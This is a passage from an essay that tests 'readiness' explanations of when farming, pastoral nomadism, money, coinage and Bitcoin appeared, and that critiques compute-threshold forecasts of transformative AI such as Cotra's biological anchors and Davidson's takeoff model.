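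Watkins raises a more damaging objection. He finds that from about 45,000 years ago, people in the region hunted smaller and smaller animals and gathered in larger and more permanent settlements, and that these trends continued steadily regardless of changes in the climate. Tortoises are a good indicator because they are easy to catch and slow to breed, and they became fewer and smaller as the number of hunters grew. If these trends continued through good climates and bad, the stable climate of the Holocene may have removed the last obstacle without causing the process.

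Watkins himself returns to a cultural explanation. He thinks that people first had to learn to hold large communities together using monuments and ceremonies, and that farming came later, to feed communities that already existed. At Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, people who had not yet taken up mixed farming set up carved stone pillars up to 5.5 metres tall. This explanation improves on "culture was not ready" because archaeologists can date the pillars without knowing when farming began.

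But the pillars raise Braidwood's question again. Jacques Cauvin, a French archaeologist, had proposed that a change in religious symbols came before farming and made it possible. In an *Editorial* for the journal Antiquity, Scarre asked why such a change did not come sooner if modern humans had existed for tens of thousands of years. Watkins's explanation depends on people having reached a certain point in cognitive evolution, and the evidence that they had is mostly the monuments themselves. The explanation is also hard to extend to Mexico, where people grew crops for thousands of years before they settled down.

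### Seasons, property and choice

Several other theories rest on a different condition. The economist Andrea Matranga argues in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) that the seasons became more extreme at the end of the ice age. Where food was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, people had to store it and stay near their stores. Once settled, they could easily take up farming. Matranga compares dates for the start of farming around the world with reconstructed climates, and finds that people invented and adopted farming more often where the seasons differed more.

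The seasonality theory passes the test of independent specification better than almost any other theory of farming, because the strength of the seasons depends largely on the Earth's orbit and tilt, which astronomers can calculate for any date without evidence of farming. Seasonality also helps explain why farming began in some regions and not others, which general climate stability does not. However, the main orbital cycle takes only about 21,000 years, so modern humans had lived through strongly seasonal periods before. Some other condition must therefore have mattered too, and the warmer and steadier climate is an obvious candidate.

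Bowles and Choi argue in *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* that farming and private property each required the other. Mobile foragers usually share what they catch, but somebody who clears a field and waits months for the harvest gains little if everyone else may eat it. Farming therefore requires private property. Yet property is hard to enforce over roaming deer and scattered berries, and becomes practical only when people have fields, houses and stores of grain. In Bowles and Choi's simulations, the two occasionally arise together and then spread. This is unlikely, but less so in a stable climate.

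It is hard to make a readiness argument when two conditions depend on each other. In Bowles and Choi's account, property rights arose together with farming, so one can't list them as a condition that had to be in place first. They also admit that property rights are much harder to detect than crops before writing existed. Storage inside houses rather than in shared pits may indicate private property. But a historian who infers property from the presence of farming, and then uses property to explain farming, is reasoning in a circle.

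Hunters may also have turned to farming because they ran out of large animals. The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us to invent civilisation* argues this, citing the drawbacks of farming: people were tied to their fields, and their stored food made them a target. Polynesian farmers who reached New Zealand and found huge flightless birds largely went back to hunting. This is good evidence that big game keeps people from farming, but much weaker evidence that losing big game makes them farm, because Australia lost its largest animals more than 40,000 years ago and its people remained foragers.

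In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow object to the idea that people were waiting for their environment to allow farming. They point out that people could have domesticated wheat by deliberate selection within a couple of centuries at most, but that it took about 3,000 years in the Near East. To them this suggests that people grew some crops when it suited them but avoided depending on those crops.

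Plenty of evidence shows that people who knew about farming often declined it. Foragers on the northern edge of Europe lived beside farmers for at least a thousand years before they took it up. Bogucki quotes an archaeologist who called the arrival of maize in the American Southwest a "monumental non-event", and concludes that a long gap between learning about farming and adopting it is normal. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues reported that people at Toda Cave in southern Uzbekistan were harvesting wild barley with stone sickles about 9,200 years ago, far from the places where barley became a crop. Knowing and harvesting the plant was evidently not enough to lead people to farm it.

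Choice explains these lags well, and California's too, but it is a much weaker answer to Braidwood's question. If people could have farmed throughout the ice age and preferred not to depend on it, then every group on every continent made the same choice for 30,000 years, and at least seven of them changed their minds within a few thousand years of one another. It seems more likely that the options changed first. After that, people could choose, but the ratchet limited how long a few could keep to their choice when the rest outnumbered them.

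### One origin or ten?

Some archaeologists think it's a mistake to look for a single explanation. People in the Near East settled before they farmed, but in Mexico they farmed first. Eastern North Americans began with sunflowers and squash, and Chinese farmers with millet and rice. Scarre asks whether "agriculture" is one phenomenon or only a name for many local cases in which people came to manage their food more closely. Rudebeck (1995), in *From Mental Progress to the Domestication of the Self*, reviews two centuries of theories and finds that they generally appeal to human nature, the nature of society or outside forces, so scholars' general beliefs about people shaped what they took the evidence to be.

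Other researchers want to bring the local findings under a general theory, usually an evolutionary one. They worry that a detailed account of one valley, however accurate, can't show whether its supposed causes really matter. Testing that requires a comparison with other valleys, both with and without the same causes.

Scarre thinks Cauvin and Richerson may both be right, at different scales, and for dates this seems correct. A global theory about climate sets an earliest date for farming. It can explain why China, like the Levant, had no farmers 25,000 years ago, which even a rich history of the Levant cannot. Local history has to explain the lag after that date, such as why eastern North Americans began farming about 6,000 years ago rather than 9,000.

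### People who move with their herds

Nomadic herding could begin only after animals were domesticated, because pastoral nomads live mainly from their herds and move to find pasture for them. Mobile foragers, who move to hunt and gather, were the original human population and needed no such precondition. Watkins dates the first domesticated sheep, goats, cattle and pigs to shortly after the first fully domesticated cereals, in Syria and south-eastern Turkey, so pastoral nomadism is a product of the farming world, not an earlier stage.

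Nomadism also has no sharp boundary. Bogucki follows the anthropologist Susan Kent in treating settled and nomadic life as two ends of a scale, with every real group somewhere in between. A village that sends its shepherds to the hills every summer is a little way from the settled end. The date when nomadism began therefore depends on how far along the scale a people must be to count as nomadic.

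In *Nomads and the Outside World* (1984), the anthropologist Anatoly Khazanov defined nomads strictly, as peoples who grew few or no crops and most of whom moved with their herds. He thought this way of life began around 1000 BC on the steppe that runs from Ukraine to Mongolia. He attributed it to a combination of long experience with herds, carts to carry a household, horses to ride, a drier climate that made steppe farming less worthwhile, and settled states nearby. The states were important, he thought, because nomads could never supply all their own needs and had to get grain and manufactured goods from farmers, by trade or by force.

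Archaeologists can date most of the conditions for nomadic herding without looking at the nomads. Ox-drawn wagons let herders spread across the open steppe from about 3000 BC. People at Botai in Kazakhstan were keeping, or at least intensively hunting, horses by about 3500 BC, but those animals were not the ancestors of today's domestic horses. Librado and colleagues (2024) conclude from ancient DNA that breeders on the western steppe produced the modern line around 2200 BC, and that it spread across Eurasia within a few centuries.

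If the lack of a good riding horse was the main thing holding back nomadic herding, Khazanov's nomads appeared roughly 1,200 years after such horses became available. If the wagon herders of 3000 BC already count as nomads, the horse wasn't an enabling condition, because they managed without it. A drier climate might finally have led herders who still farmed a little to give up farming. Lake sediments and pollen can show when the steppe dried, but dryness is a matter of degree, and Khazanov gives no figure for how dry it had to be before crops weren't worth growing.

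People in the Andes domesticated llamas and alpacas thousands of years before Europeans arrived. The high plateau is cold, dry and poor for crops. There were farmers in the valleys to trade with, and eventually a powerful state. Yet Khazanov and others report that no independent pastoral society arose there, so herds, harsh country and farming neighbours were evidently not enough to produce one.

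Andean herders had no riding animals or carts and did not milk their herds, but nomadic herding requires none of these. A llama can carry a modest pack but not an adult rider. The Maasai of East Africa, however, became one of the world's best-known pastoral peoples on foot, using donkeys for baggage. Milk lets a family live off a herd without killing it, but the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia built up large reindeer herds for meat and skins without milking them. Many of the Chukchi's trading partners were coastal hunters of seals and walrus rather than farmers.

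| People | Riding, carts or sleds | Milk | Farming neighbours | Independent pastoral society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steppe nomads | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maasai | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chukchi | Yes | No | Few | Yes |
| Andean herders | No | No | Yes | Reportedly not |

The table suggests that a herding people needs either milk or animals that can pull or carry its members, and the Andes had neither. This rule fits all four cases, but only because it was made to fit them. Testing it would require herding peoples who are not in the table. Terrain is a good rival explanation. In the Andes a few days' walk can take someone from high pasture down to potato fields and on to maize, so one community could run all of them and had little reason to split into herders and farmers. On the steppe the nearest good farmland might be hundreds of miles away. Because the Andes are a single case,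 it is hard to separate the effect of the animals from that of the terrain.

The Andes may not be an exception. The Peruvian anthropologist Jorge Flores Ochoa described alpaca herders at Paratía who grew almost nothing and got their food by trading with farmers. This dependence doesn't distinguish them from the steppe nomads, who by Khazanov's own account also depended on farmers. The difference must then be political, since the steppe nomads had their own chiefs and armies while Andean herders generally lived within larger communities. That is a reasonable distinction, but a theory about pasture and milk cannot explain it.

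Philip Salzman, an anthropologist who lived with Baluch herders in south-eastern Iran, doubts that any single cause explains every case of pastoral nomadism. The Baluch moved to find pasture and water, but also to harvest dates, and herders elsewhere have moved to reach markets or to get away from governments. If Salzman is right, domesticated herds are the only condition that all pastoral nomads share, and several combinations of other conditions have been enough to produce nomadism. Pastoral nomadism could not have begun before herds were domesticated, some ten thousand years ago. Predicting more precisely when it would begin in a particular place requires knowing which combination applied there, and so far scholars have worked that out only for peoples who did become nomads.

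## Did money appear because barter had become too costly?

Under barter, a herder who has wool and wants grain must find a farmer who has grain to spare and wants wool. Many textbooks say that money arose from this difficulty. As the archaeologist Mikael Fauvelle summarizes their account in *Shell Money*, people first swapped goods directly, but as economies grew, it became impractical to keep finding partners who wanted exactly what one had, so traders settled on a few goods that almost everyone would take. This is a readiness argument in which the growth of trade is the condition and money is the outcome.

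In *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), the economist William Stanley Jevons wrote that barter requires a "double coincidence", in which each party has what the other wants. He described a Parisian singer whose share of the takings from a concert in the Society Islands was three pigs, 23 turkeys, 44 chickens, 5,000 coconuts and some fruit. She could not eat much of it and had to feed the fruit to the animals.

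Suppose that people trade ten goods, and that each person has one of them and wants another, chosen at random. About one partner in ten has what a given trader wants, and about one in ten of those wants what the trader has, so only about one partner in a hundred will do. A seller who takes money only has to have the right good, and turns up about one time in ten. The trader must first get the money, though, by finding a buyer, which takes another ten meetings or so. With *n* goods:

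> average number of meetings = *n*² by barter, 2*n* with money

With ten goods, barter takes 100 meetings and money takes 20. With a hundred goods, the figures are 10,000 and 200. The saving grows with the number of goods, as the textbook account requires, but the formula doesn't show when barter becomes unworkable. Even with three goods, money reduces the number of meetings from nine to six, and people surely traded three kinds of goods long before they had money. To explain why money appeared when it did, a defender of the argument would have to say how much trouble people will put up with, and could not infer this from the date when money appeared.

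Jevons named two other difficulties with barter. A hundred goods have 4,950 exchange ratios between them, and a tailor cannot cut up a coat to pay for a loaf. People could solve the problem of ratios without handing over money, by valuing everything in silver or barley.

### Goods that are easy to resell

Even if money would save everyone trouble, somebody has to be the first to give up useful goods for something they don't need. The Austrian economist Carl Menger (1892), in *On the Origins of Money*, explained how this could happen without a law or an agreement:

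1. Some goods are easier to resell than others. A dealer who has to sell corn in a hurry may lose a few pence, but someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts loses far more.
2. A trader who cannot find a direct swap therefore does well to accept a good that is easier to resell, even without any use for it.
3. At first only the shrewdest traders do this. Others see them prosper and copy them.
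4. Each person who accepts the good for resale makes it easier for everyone else to resell, which gives them more reason to accept it.
5. Eventually everybody takes it, and it has become money.

Menger thought that gold and silver usually won because many people wanted them and because they were scarce, durable, divisible and easy to carry. He rejected the idea that rulers had created money by decree, arguing that people would have remembered such an important event and that there was no reliable record of one. However, there is also no record of a barter market turning into one that used money.

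He also made a readiness claim of his own, that the more advanced nations adopted precious metals "as soon as a sufficient supply of them had been collected". He gives no figure for a sufficient supply, so his theory offers some guidance on which goods should become money but very little on when.

### One set of conditions, two outcomes

Menger's fourth step also works in reverse. If few people accept a good for resale, others have less reason to accept it. In *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, Kiyotaki and Wright (1989) analysed imaginary economies whose members specialise, meet at random and trade only on the spot. Which goods became money depended partly on the goods themselves and partly on people's beliefs. Currency with no other use could also circulate.

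*A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Kiyotaki and Wright, 1993) presents a simpler model, which *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (Rupert, Schindler and colleagues, 2000) explains step by step. Goods perish at once, so nobody can use them as money, but some people start with durable tokens that have no other use. Someone who holds a token cannot barter until they have spent it. In the simplest case, producing goods and storing tokens cost nothing.

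Should a trader give up goods for a token? Let *a* be the share of sellers who accept tokens, and let *y* be the chance that someone who has what the trader wants also wants what the trader has. When the trader meets someone with the right good, a token will buy it with probability *a*, and barter will get it with probability *y*. So:

> accept the token if *a* > *y*, and refuse it if *a* < *y*

In the example with ten goods, *y* is one in ten. Each person does best to accept tokens if everyone else does, and to refuse them if nobody else does. There is also a balance point where exactly one seller in ten accepts tokens, but a small change in expectations would tip the economy towards one of the other two outcomes.

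So the same goods, tastes and traders can produce an economy with money or one without it. The growth of trade still matters, because with a hundred goods *y* falls to one in a hundred, and far fewer people have to accept tokens before it makes sense for others to do the same. But everyone refusing tokens remains a stable outcome however many goods there are. A large variety of goods therefore makes money more likely but isn't sufficient for it. A defender of the readiness argument could make the conditions sufficient by adding that people expected one another to accept money. But the main evidence for that expectation is that people did accept it, which means that they had money.

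Defenders reasonably reply that silver and cowrie shells had uses other than as money. When Rupert and colleagues let the token give its owner some benefit, as an ornament would, they find a range of cases in which the only stable outcome is that everyone accepts it. If the benefit is too large, people keep the token instead of spending it. For goods within that range, conditions do determine whether they become money. To tell whether silver was in the range, we would need to know how much its owners enjoyed it compared with the things it could buy.

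### The missing barter economies

The textbook account also lacks direct evidence. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in *Barter and Economic Disintegration* (1985) that "no example of a barter economy, pure and simple, has ever been described," and nobody has observed money emerging from one. Barter itself is common, but mostly among people who already know money. In 1979–80 Humphrey studied the Lhomi, farmers and traders in north-east Nepal who bartered most of what they exchanged. Headmen in the same region had collected taxes in rupees in the nineteenth century, when its people seem to have been richer. Humphrey concludes that barter there results from economic decline rather than being a survival from a time before money.

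The Lhomi also avoid most of the effort of searching for trading partners, because they barter at customary times and places with people they know. A calculation based on random meetings therefore greatly overestimates that effort.

In *On the invention of money* (2011), a reply to the economist Robert Murphy, David Graeber asks why neighbours would insist on immediate payment. A hunter who has no use for arrowheads today can still give the arrowhead maker a beaver pelt, and the maker will owe him a favour. If people can wait to be repaid, they don't need a double coincidence of wants. Graeber adds that in steady trade between strangers, each side already knows what the other wants.

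Some earlier ethnographers thought barter was widespread. Chapman's *Barter as a Universal Mode of Exchange* quotes two of them. Thurnwald wrote in 1932 that even hunters and gatherers barter regularly, and Herskovits wrote in 1952 that barter was by far the most prevalent mode of exchange in the trade of nonliterate societies. They and Humphrey can all be right if people bartered with outsiders but got most of what they needed from their own households and kin.

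Murphy replied that barter need only have been widespread for a short time. Graeber calls this special pleading, but Murphy has a point. If barter economies soon turned into monetary ones, as Menger's mechanism suggests, anthropologists who arrived thousands of years later would find none. But they would also find none if such economies had never existed, so Murphy's reply explains why the lack of examples doesn't refute the theory but provides no evidence for it.

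Other economists explain the need for money by the limits of credit. According to Humphrey, Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that people need money when they cannot tell whether a buyer will pay later. In Rupert and colleagues' model, money is likewise useful only because traders are anonymous and nobody can enforce long-term promises. This is consistent with Graeber's view that neighbours who remember one another's debts have little need of money.

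This changes the condition from "too many goods for barter" to "regular trade with people whom one cannot trust to pay later". The new condition is better because archaeologists can use foreign shells and stone to date long-distance trade without knowing whether the traders had money. Fauvelle (2025), in *The Trade Theory of Money*, argues that money arose in this kind of trade, and that many societies without states used it where debts and favours would have been impractical. Graeber objects that merchants carrying silver would have attracted robbers, and that the Phoenicians, the great traders of the Mediterranean, were among the last to adopt coins. The Phoenicians' late adoption of coins is weak evidence about money in general, since merchants can pay with uncoined silver by weight.

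Another theory traces money to taxes. *Economics, Anthropology and the Origin of Money as a Bargaining Counter* quotes Randall Wray's view that money began as the unit in which palaces measured what people owed them. Graeber mainly credits Mesopotamian temples, which he does not regard as states. Their accountants set a shekel of silver equal to the barley that would give a worker two meals a day for a month. The Sumerians never made scales fine enough to weigh the silver for one cask of beer, though they could have, so he infers that people bought beer on credit and used silver only to calculate the debt. He suggests that fines for injuries could also have led people to work out exact equivalents. Medieval Welsh laws, for example, priced the contents of a house down to the floorboards.

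Historians can use temple records to date a unit of account without assuming anything about barter. But these records do not explain shells that passed between peoples who had neither temples nor taxes. Graeber thinks money probably had many origins, and on this evidence he is right. To find out when the conditions for money were in place, a historian must first decide whether "money" means a unit for measuring debts or an object that changes hands.

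### Coins in Lydia, India and China

Coins cannot have been a response to barter, because people in Mesopotamia had been measuring value in silver for some two thousand years before anyone made a coin. According to *On the Origin of Specie*, the earliest coins that archaeologists can date come from Ephesus, in what is now Turkey, and are made of electrum, an alloy of gold and silver. Ancient writers credited the neighbouring Lydians with the invention. The Bundesbank's *The “invention” of the coin* says it probably happened in the seventh century BC, and that there is still no entirely satisfactory explanation of why.

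Trade and skill with metals were not enough to bring about coinage, since other peoples had both and did not make coins until later. VoxEU's *The profitability of early coinage* reports that the Phoenicians began only in the middle of the fifth century BC, Egypt late in the fourth and Rome around 300. A second VoxEU article says that coinage would have been "child's play" for the Phoenicians, Mesopotamians and Egyptians. They can hardly have lacked the idea, since their Greek neighbours were already using coins.

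One explanation for why the Greeks took to coins more readily than their neighbours is that the neighbours had less to gain. The historian David Schaps suggests that the Greeks took to coins because they had adopted advanced monetary habits more recently. In *War and Peace, Imitation and Innovation, Backwardness and Development* (2014), he calls it paradoxical that the "more primitive" society was the more open to innovation. This is awkward for a theory in which the busiest commercial societies should have been ready first. The second VoxEU article adds that the Greeks almost surely subsidised their coins, which would make a government's willingness to pay one of the conditions for coinage.

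India and China may have invented coins independently. The American Numismatic Society's *Ancient and Medieval East and South Asia* dates their first coins to about the same time as Lydia's, whereas VoxEU dates them much later. Indians may instead have got the idea from the Persians, who had learned of coins from the Lydians and Greeks. The Persians conquered Gandhara, in the north-west of the subcontinent, where punch-marked silver bars circulated, and Indians further east may have copied these bars. But the bars differ from the die-struck coins used elsewhere in the Persian Empire, and Boston University's *Independent Invention of Coinage in India?* (2026) raises the possibility that the Persians issued them because their Indian subjects already used something similar. There is too little archaeological evidence to decide.

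Whether India copied Persia affects how strong the coincidence is as evidence. If three peoples were each equally likely to begin making coins at any time in a span of 2,500 years, and did so independently, the chance that all three would begin within 300 years of one another is about 4 per cent. That is low enough that it would suggest a shared cause. If India copied Persia, only two independent cases remain, and the chance rises to about 23 per cent, which is not remarkable.

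If coinage in Lydia, India and China had a shared cause, nobody has clearly identified it. All three regions had metalworkers and trade, but so did Egypt, which did not invent coins. The gold content of electrum varies from lump to lump, which made a stamp useful in Lydia, but this cannot explain silver coins in India or cast bronze coins in China.

### Bitcoin's missing years

Historians of the digital currency Bitcoin have an advantage over historians of coins, because they know when most of its parts became available. Anyone can copy a digital coin, so a currency needs some way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. Earlier systems relied on a company to check for this. In Bitcoin, many computers keep a shared list of payments and compete to solve puzzles that require a lot of calculation. The winner adds the next batch of payments, and everyone accepts the list that took the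 most calculation to produce. To rewrite the list, a cheat would need more computing power than all the honest participants together.

The pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in November 2008. In *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* (2011), Gwern argues that it needed no new mathematics and dates its parts:

| Part | Use | Date | Years before November 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | Lets owners sign payments | 1976 | 32 |
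| Hash trees | Condense many records into a short fingerprint | 1979 | 29 |
| Cryptographic timestamps | Fix the order of records | 1991 | 17 |
| Proof-of-work | Makes it costly to add to the list | 1992–93 | 15–16 |
| Modern peer-to-peer networks | Share the list without a central computer | 1999 | 9 |
| Practical Byzantine fault tolerance | Lets computers agree when some are faulty or dishonest | 1999 | 9 |
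| SHA-256 | Computes the fingerprints | 2001 | 7 |

Gwern says that all the pieces were in place at least eight years earlier, though the table gives seven. An older function, SHA-1, could probably have replaced SHA-256, which would make the wait nine years. Gwern also cites Bonneau and Miller, who in 2014 described a cryptocurrency without public-key cryptography and concluded that one had been possible even before 1976.

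Computers were probably good enough well before 2008. Nakamoto calculated that the list's headers, at 80 bytes every ten minutes, would take up 4.2 megabytes a year. Gwern points out that adding a batch every twenty minutes instead would have halved this for 1990s computers, and that few people at the time objected that digital currencies required expensive computers.

Gwern's own explanation is that cryptographers found the design ugly. It wastes computing power on purpose, makes every payment public and came without the security proofs they expect. Their first reactions were almost all hostile. Nick Szabo, who had proposed a similar system called bit gold in 1998, says he knew of only two other people before Nakamoto who liked the general idea enough to pursue it. Szabo and Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn think Gwern underrates the invention. Wilcox-O'Hearn had tried on and off for fifteen years to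 design a decentralised payment system, and was not sure a practical one was possible until he saw Bitcoin work. If they are right, the table leaves out one part, the idea of how to combine the others.

Like the token in Kiyotaki and Wright's model, Bitcoin was worth accepting only if others would accept it too. Earlier digital currencies such as DigiCash depended on companies and disappeared when those companies failed. Bitcoin could keep running with a handful of users, so it could survive until more people were willing to accept it.

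Defenders of a readiness argument can account for the delay if they state the expected lag in advance. At the rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, 41 per cent of inventions take longer than nine years, so Bitcoin's delay would need no special explanation. But if Bitcoin had been possible since 1976, the probability of so long a delay would be only 4 per cent, and defenders would have to give up either that date or the rate.

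The cryptographers' distaste can explain why the rate was low, because it left very few people trying. Anyone can check for that distaste in the messages they wrote before Bitcoin succeeded. But it cannot explain why Bitcoin came in 2008, because they disliked the design just as much when Nakamoto published it. The cryptographer Ben Laurie asked what had changed in the previous ten years to make such a system work, and said that nothing had, as far as he could see. A defender who replies that the world was finally ready for an ugly design is again inferring the condition from the outcome.

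Wei Dai, who proposed another forerunner of Bitcoin, thinks that without Nakamoto the world might have waited ten more years for it. Even someone who knew in 2001 that every part existed, and that Bitcoin's arrival rate was 0.1 a year, could have been 90 per cent confident only that it would arrive within about 23 years.

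## Can a computing threshold date transformative AI?

Anyone who thought in 2001 that Bitcoin was due had a list of parts to tick off but nothing to measure. People who forecast AI do have something to measure. Computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades, so if AI as capable as people arrives once developers have enough of it, a forecaster needs to know only how much is enough and how fast the supply is growing:

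> years to wait = orders of magnitude still missing ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Suppose developers need a trillion times as much computing as they have, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If the supply grows 3.6-fold each year, they gain 0.56 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6) and wait about 22 years. If it grows 10.7-fold, they gain 1.03 orders a year and wait about 12 years.

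Even a large error in the threshold can shift the forecast date less than an error in the growth rate. If developers need a thousand times more computing than the forecaster thought, the date is about five years later at the slower growth rate and three years later at the faster one. Mistaking one growth rate for the other shifts the date by ten years.

### From running a brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988), which Eliezer Yudkowsky retells in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec started from the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. From past trends, he predicted that the most powerful computers would reach that speed by about 2010, and he expected human-level AI around then. Supercomputers reached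 that speed before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow.

In an essay that is mostly invented dialogue, Yudkowsky has Moravec argue that even an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of growth in computing power. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that Moravec was right to estimate only the computation needed to run a mind. Most AI today also needs training, in which developers adjust a model's internal numbers, called parameters, using enormous numbers of examples. Training takes vastly more computation than running the model for a second. Moravec could hardly have known this, because people who built a chess program in 1988 mostly just wrote it and then ran it.

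Later forecasters therefore changed the condition from enough computing to run a brain to enough computing to train one. Changing the condition is the usual way to repair a readiness argument after a counterexample, and it is legitimate here because anyone can count the operations in a training run without knowing whether the result will be transformative.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast with the new condition, in a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and took her answers from biology, so people call them "biological anchors". One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. The most important ones suppose that developers train a model about as large as the brain, which takes roughly:

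> training computation = operations per second × number of examples × seconds per example

The last factor, the time horizon, is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, but managing a project may take months. The table uses round figures of 10¹⁶ operations a second and 10¹³ examples, which Yudkowsky attributes to the report. It also shows how many orders of magnitude more computation is needed than for GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, which took about 10²³ operations to train.

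| Time per example | Training computation | Orders beyond GPT-3 | Wait at 3.6 times a year | Wait at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 10²⁹ | 6 | 11 years | 6 years |
| One day | 10³⁴ | 11 | 20 years | 11 years |
| One year | 3 × 10³⁶ | 13.5 | 24 years | 13 years |

The highest anchor is the computation done by the brains of all animals in evolutionary history, well over 10⁴⁰ operations. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, tiny worms. Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were too low.

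Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would close the gap. The relevant measure is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by gains in how efficiently developers use it. If a better method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles. Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance that the necessary computing would be affordable by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the essayist Scott Alexander.

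If training computation grew by a factor of 3.6 every year, it would increase by twelve orders of magnitude by 2042, not 2052. The later date presumably reflects slower growth later on, since no company can keep multiplying its spending every year. In a later model built on Cotra's, for instance, training's share of the world's computing reaches a cap, after which the computation in the largest training runs grows by only about 25 per cent a year.

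### Where the ten years went

Alexander revisited the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thinks Cotra was right about a great deal, including that AI would improve mainly through more computing and that companies would build giant data centres to supply it. But he no longer finds a median in the 2050s plausible, and most of the forecasts he now hears fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

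His explanation relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. Companies increased the computation itself by a factor of 3.6 a year, where Cotra's figures imply about 2.8. (That 3.6 also appears in the forecast is a coincidence.) The larger error was in algorithmic progress, the yearly gain in efficiency, which she had put at 1.3 and Epoch AI put at 3.0. Correcting one input at a time in the example with 12 missing orders shows how much each mattered:

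| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth | Years to gain 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 22 |
| Computation only | 4.7 | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3 | 13 |
| Both | 10.7 | 12 |

Cotra had warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the requirement halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered the yearly gain to 1.3 times because researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet do so for a transformative model.

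Her caution accounts for less than half of the error. If she had used 1.7, total growth would have been about 4.7 times a year and the wait about 18 years, which is still six years too long. The rest of the error came from the paper's choice of task, matching AlexNet, which had become easy. Alexander reports that later research found measured progress to be up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers had already made the simple improvements.

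Cotra also allowed for no uncertainty in the growth rate, the input with the most effect on the date. She spread her probability over thresholds many orders of magnitude apart, but used single numbers for how fast algorithms would improve and computing would get cheaper. As a result, she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, objected to the single numbers in 2022 and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed.

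The "actual" growth rate is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that software improvements, including better data, now reduce the computation needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a reduction of about 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200, in the computation needed to match a level that another developer has already reached. If computation grows 3.6-fold a year, Epoch AI's range means that gaining 12 orders of magnitude takes anywhere from 5 to 14 years. Even the slow end is much faster than Cotra expected, so she clearly underestimated the rate, though by an uncertain amount.

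### A threshold that moved

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy extended Cotra's model. In Davidson's version, AI that can do part of the work of AI research speeds up further progress, and its profits attract more investment. Alexander says this moved the median by about ten years, to 2043. He adds that when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into the model, the result was about 2030, "which matches the current vibes".

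Contrary to what this suggests, correcting the growth rate wasn't enough. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be the recalculation Alexander has in mind, makes two changes to Davidson's model. It raises growth in effective compute from about 2.5 to 12 times a year and lowers the computation needed for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
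|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The figure of 2030 is an average over several scenarios that include both changes. So the lower threshold matters at least as much as the faster growth. The threshold came from a judgement about AI systems, not from biology. The systems of late 2024, which had used about 10²⁷ operations of effective compute, were judged able to automate about 2.5 per cent of the tasks in AI research. Davidson had estimated that going from 1 per cent of tasks to all of them takes six more orders of magnitude. Most of those six were still to come, which puts the threshold at roughly 2 × 10³² operations.

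It's reasonable to learn from how well existing AI performs, but the new threshold depends on someone's impression of how much AI can already do, which *Takeoff speeds update* itself calls "hard to ground empirically". With other assumptions, the date ranges from 2026 to 2035. In the fastest scenario, AI could automate every task by the end of 2026, which had not happened by early December. Because the threshold changed along with the growth rate, the 2030 date can't show that Cotra's anchors were right.

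Agreement with current opinion is also weak support for a forecast based on effective compute. Many people who now expect transformative AI around 2030 reached that view partly by extrapolating effective compute, so their opinion is not an independent check.

### Does the model repeat its assumption?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's report was an elaborate restatement of the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing, will continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough computing power for anything, even simulating hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

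Alexander replies that continued growth is one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits the Earth first, and that the model is useful because it calculates a date from it. Both have a point. Under any steady growth, the formula reaches every finite threshold, so the claim that AI will arrive *eventually* follows almost directly from assuming growth and a sufficient threshold, but the date does not. The meteor comparison is too generous, though, because every change in the growth rate changes the date, while a meteor either hits or doesn't.

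Nostalgebraist also complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong inputs and done too little research on others, such as the forecast of algorithmic progress. This was almost an aside, but it turned out to be the most accurate part of the criticism. Alexander agrees that her seemingly complicated model depended on one or two numbers, some of them little more than guesses.

### One visible line and one invisible one

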